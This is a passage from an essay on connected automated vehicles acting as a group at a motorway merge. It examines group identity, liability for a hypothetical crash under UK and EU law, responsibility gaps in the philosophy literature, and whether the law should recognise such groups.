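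A gateway is less suitable for negotiating a merge. Suppose it adds 0.1 seconds to each of the three messages (request, response and confirmation). The merge in the time budget would then take 3.74 seconds, still within the four seconds Car 1 requested. With the longer, one-second negotiation, it would take 4.24 seconds and miss the deadline. Translation can also lose meaning if one format has a field for promised actions and the other has one only for predicted actions. Cars that often cross between systems would do better to carry both sets of software and certificates.

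Nesting is the only one of these remedies that can extend a group agent, because it gives the regions a goal they can use to settle conflicts between them. Gateways extend the shared picture, which may be all that distant vehicles need.

### Does a group keep its identity as cars pass through?

A car driving at 30 m/s through ten adjoining areas, each 600 metres long, joins and leaves ten groups in 200 seconds. At that speed, each roadside group has an entirely new set of moving members every 20 seconds.

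This need not destroy the group, since a group agent in Lewis-Martin's sense can outlast its members. A roadside group can outlast its members if its picture of the road, its goal and its rules for choosing plans stay in place. When Unit A passes Car 1's data to Unit B, Car 1 joins B's group, but the two groups remain distinct. Car 1 also remains the same agent, because it keeps its own planner and is still going to the airport.

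Unlike a roadside group, a platoon keeps its members as it moves, so it can cross ten roadside areas and still be the same platoon. It also persists if other cars gradually replace its members, provided the newcomers adopt the same spacing, order and goal. If all the cars leave at once, the platoon ends, whereas a roadside group could have no cars overnight and resume in the morning.

Car 3 can therefore belong to a platoon and a roadside group at the same time, and their goals may conflict. The roadside unit may try to open the line for Car 1 while the platoon tries to keep its gaps short. Each group keeps a separate identity, but they need a rule for which goal takes priority while they overlap.

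A group is least persistent when passing cars only agree on a merge, because nothing carries over to the next negotiation. Three different cars may make the same agreement at the same ramp a minute later, but they are a new group following the same rules.

Almost everything that persists in a roadside group is in the roadside unit and the organisation that runs it. So whether cars pass through one lasting group or form a series of short-lived ones depends on whether the unit counts as a member. The result on the fifth agency test depended on the same question.

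## Who answers for what a group of vehicles does?

If a group that exists only for one merge causes a crash, the injured person still needs somebody to claim against.

Suppose the ramp is in Britain and the motorway has a third lane, where a human driver is travelling in Car 6, which has no radio. A taxi company operates Car 5, and private owners are riding in the other four automated cars. All five compute the same plan from shared data, using a method from a published standard:

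1. Car 3 drops back to make room for Car 1.
2. Car 5, in the middle lane, speeds up and leaves a space behind it.
3. Car 4 moves into that space so that it doesn't have to brake behind Car 3.

The driver of Car 6 notices the same space, signals, and moves into it from the other side. Car 4 hits Car 6, and the driver breaks an arm.

Investigators find no fault in any component. Car 4 signalled, and when it began to move, the space was empty. The roadside unit reported Car 6's position correctly, and every message arrived on time. All five planners predicted that Car 6 would stay in its lane, as their specifications allowed. But no specification covered how a human driver might respond when several cars open a space together.

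### Tracing the claims

The injured driver may not have to work out who was at fault. Part 1 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The rule covers only vehicles on a government list, which we can assume includes all five cars.

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, a vehicle that partly caused an accident counts as having caused it, so Car 4's insurer can't refuse to pay on the grounds that Car 5 opened the space. The driver might also claim from the insurers of Cars 3 and 5, but a court would have to decide whether those cars, which never touched Car 6, helped to cause the crash. If the driver's loss is £40,000 and the court finds the driver a quarter to blame, the insurers owe £30,000.

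Car 4's insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable under common law or product liability law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), a law firm's summary.

| Possible defendant | What the insurer would argue | The likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the cars | The cars were defective, or the makers designed them carelessly | Each car met its specification and moved as a careful driver might |
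| Operator of Car 5 | The taxi company ran its car carelessly | The company took no part in the merge and had no warning of a problem |
| Road authority | The roadside unit gave poor information | The unit reported Car 6 correctly and gave no orders |
| Message supplier | The software lost, delayed or altered a message | Every message arrived intact and on time |

The claim against the makers is probably the strongest, because meeting a specification is not a complete defence. The test in product liability law is whether a product is as safe as people have a right to expect, and a court could decide that the specification was not strict enough. Drivers often move into open spaces, so the makers could have foreseen the problem. If Car 1 had proposed the plan, the maker of Cars 1 and 4 would be the obvious defendant, since its software would have suggested the lane change and carried it out.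 But when all five cars compute the plan, each maker can blame the others.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product under the directive, and courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to the product at issue. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. These rules would make it harder for manufacturers to shift blame to each other. But a claim still requires at least one defective product, and no one sold the vehicles' joint plan as a product.

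### Is there a responsibility gap?

Compensation settles who pays, but not whether anyone did wrong. List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap, which has three conditions:

- Something that can act, but that we don't hold responsible, does a certain thing.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

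At the ramp, the third condition fails for each car considered separately. A careful human driver could have sped up as Car 5 did, or changed lanes as Car 4 did, without deserving blame. But if one person had controlled all five cars, we would probably blame that person for opening a space next to Car 6 and sending another car into it. So the crash leaves a responsibility gap only if the group itself acted, and it may have been an accident if the cars were five separate agents.

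List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses an accident of this kind. Pedestrians in a town centre happen to converge in an unforeseeable way, and people are hurt in the stampede that follows, although neither the pedestrians nor the authorities did anything wrong. List thinks that nobody is responsible, and that the crowd is too unstructured to bear responsibility itself.

List contrasts this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. He argues that the company itself should have answered for it.

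The ramp group falls between these cases. The cars had a plan, which the pedestrians did not, but unlike the ferry company, the group had no managers, no money and no later chance to do better. However, the planning method existed before the merge and will produce the same plan again unless somebody changes it.

Investigators should therefore look at the people behind the method before concluding there is a responsibility gap. On List's account, people share responsibility for what an artificial system does if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. Nobody operated the five cars in this sense, but engineers designed the method and regulators allowed it on the road. If they should have foreseen that a driver might take the space, this is ordinary negligence.

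### Moral machines or somebody to pay

To prevent responsibility gaps, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance would back that responsibility.

To be fit in this sense, a system must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on those judgements. It also needs the relevant information and control over what it does. List acknowledges that early AI systems come nowhere near meeting these conditions, and describes two ways to build one that meets them. Engineers could program moral rules in advance, which makes the system easier to check, but morality is very hard to write down this way. Or they could train a car on thousands of traffic situations labelled with the right response, which might come closer to human judgement but would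 be harder to verify.

Neither method would necessarily have prevented the crash. Car 4 could have checked its lane change and correctly found it permissible. Some part of the system would also have had to evaluate the whole plan, including its effect on a driver who had no say in it.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability: A Comment on List* rejects both halves of the proposal. It argues that the demand for moral machines is too onerous, because engineers may never manage to build them and society would lose great benefits by waiting. Its example is medical AI, which could diagnose patients more accurately than doctors without being a moral agent, while regulators keep checking its performance.

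The same argument is strong for cars. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo research in which its cars drove 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. Keeping such cars off the road until they can reason about morality could lead to more deaths.

List's alternative is to transfer liability to somebody else, for instance by making owners or operators pay even if they did nothing wrong. According to the reply, this punishes people who, by assumption, are not fully responsible, so we need some independent reason for choosing them, beyond wanting somebody to hold responsible. A company's directors have agreed to answer for certain things the company does, but there may be nobody who has agreed to do so for an AI system. The reply suggests no-fault insurance, which compensates victims without blaming anyone.

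This objection is easier to meet for a single car. Motorists already have to insure against the harm their vehicles do, and insurers accept the risk in return for a premium, so the rule that makes Car 4's insurer pay can be justified without any theory about AI. The objection is much stronger for the group, because the owner of Car 2 agreed to insure Car 2, not every plan its software might join for four seconds.

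### Can a group of robots be blamed?

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that neither groups nor robots are fit to bear moral responsibility, for a different reason in each case.

A group such as a company may hold views that its members don't, but the members set it up to work that way to suit their purposes. The group can also act only through members who control their own actions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that holding the group itself responsible would be unfair, because the ultimate responsibility lies with the members.

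This argument doesn't carry over fully to robots, since a robot can eventually act without its makers' continuous control. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore turn to the robot's history. They use a thought experiment from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which two people have identical minds, but one developed her values authentically and the other had hers implanted by manipulation. Only the first is autonomous. Even a robot with every capacity that morality requires would resemble the second person, because engineers gave it those capacities.

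One might reply that parents and teachers shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who grows up with his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects all of this and campaigns for peace. They doubt that a robot could change this way. But if it could, being made in a factory would seem a weaker reason to excuse it. The disagreement with List matters mostly for future machines, since today's cars don't make moral judgements.

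Together, the two arguments imply that if a group's responsibility passes to its members, and the members are robots, it must pass on to the people who made or deployed them. This would apply to the cars at the ramp. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, also argue against including robots in a responsible group of humans and machines, because if robots can't be moral agents, they can't carry part of the responsibility either. So adding the makers' engineers to the group would not let the cars take a share of the blame.

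### The European experts' answer

The European Commission's expert group took a similar position by using the word "agent" only for human individuals in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Santoni de Sio (2021) explains in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* that the 14 experts spoke for themselves, not the Commission, so their 20 recommendations are not legally binding.

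Most usefully, they divide responsibility into five kinds, each of which can have a gap. The table applies the five kinds to the crash.

| Kind of responsibility | What is missing if there is a gap | At the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Clear duties | Nobody had the duty to test joint plans around human drivers |
| Virtue | The will and skill to fulfil one's duties | An engineer who noticed the risk might have feared raising it |
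| Accountability | Somebody who can explain what happened | Each maker can explain only its own car |
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Perhaps nobody does |
| Liability | Somebody who must compensate the victim | Car 4's insurer pays |

British law closes only the last of these gaps. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that insurance should never let companies avoid preventing or explaining harm. They also warn against scapegoating, such as blaming a user for a crash when the car handed over control only a split second before.

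One recommendation for preventing gaps in culpability is that every organisation, network and technology have at least one human with enough power, knowledge and moral awareness to answer for it. A carmaker can appoint such a person. Nobody can appoint one for a group of cars that forms and dissolves within seconds, but someone could answer for the method the cars use to plan together. That person would need records from all five cars. List mentions a proposed "ethical black box", which continuously records a machine's sensor data and internal status. Investigators could reconstruct the joint plan from five such recorders with synchronised clocks.

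### Does any law give duties to the group?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will require every authorised self-driving car to always have a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. If nobody in the car is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. A person who sits ready to take over will usually not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

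Most of this is not yet in force. Permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation.

None of these provisions gives duties to a temporary group. An authorisation can cover a type of vehicle or particular vehicles that it identifies, so it might cover a fixed platoon of lorries run by one company, but it can't identify in advance five unrelated vehicles that happen to meet at a ramp. The regulator can also sanction only self-driving entities and licensed operators, not the message supplier or the road authority, unless they take on one of those roles.

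The legal test for a traffic infraction has the same limit. The test is whether a person in control of the vehicle would have committed an offence by doing what the vehicle did. A person in control of Car 4 probably would not have. The test does not cover how we would judge one person who controlled all five cars.

The Act does reach beyond the individual car in one way, by defining a vehicle's "equipment" to include electronic equipment outside it that interacts with equipment inside it. Taken literally, this makes the roadside unit and the other cars' radios and computers part of Car 4's equipment, and gives each of the other cars an equally broad set. The companies behind the cars could therefore each have to answer for much the same machines, which gives them a good reason to check what plans their cars accept.

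The government's draft safety principles also concern single vehicles. According to the consultation, if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent human driver, automated vehicles collectively will meet that standard too. This may be true of average crash rates, but not necessarily of joint behaviour. The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation in San Francisco were each acting carefully, but together they blocked roads. The Act requires yearly monitoring of automated vehicles' general performance, which could reveal such problems if the government collects data on joint manoeuvres.

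### If the law recognised the group

Parliament could make the ramp group a legal person, as companies are. The injured driver could then bring one claim against the group, and a court would judge the plan as a whole. That would be fairer than judging the five movements separately, because each was reasonable on its own.

The first practical problem is deciding which cars belong to the group. Car 2 only kept its speed, so it is unclear whether its owner should share the cost. If membership ended whenever a car withdrew, software could withdraw a car a tenth of a second before a collision, so the law would have to set membership at the moment the cars accept the plan. The group would also need an address. The 2024 Act requires regulated companies to be reachable by post and electronically at all times, but the ramp group would dissolve before anyone could contact it.

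The group would also need money for compensation, which a common fund could raise by charging a small fee for every joint manoeuvre. Suppose cars make ten million joint manoeuvres a day, and one in 100 million causes a crash that costs £50,000. The fund would pay for one crash every ten days, or about £1.8 million a year, and a fee of 0.05 pence per manoeuvre would cover it. These figures are invented, but compensation would probably be cheap if crashes were rare.

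However, a fund like this is no-fault insurance, and it would work just as well if the law never called the group an agent. Recognizing the group as an agent could also do harm if makers used it to shift blame for their designs onto the group. Critics raised this objection when a 2017 European Parliament report suggested legal personhood for advanced robots. List replies that personhood need not excuse the people involved, any more than a company's legal status excuses its directors. He also thinks the law should grant personhood only if doing so serves humans and perhaps other living creatures.

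By that standard, the law should probably regulate the planning method instead of the group. It could require a named company to test the method around human drivers, keep the combined records, and withdraw the method after a crash like this one. A court could then ask whether that company had allowed for drivers like the one in Car 6. If a roadside unit directs the merge, the choice is even simpler, because the organisation that runs the unit already has an address and a budget and will still exist after the merge is over.
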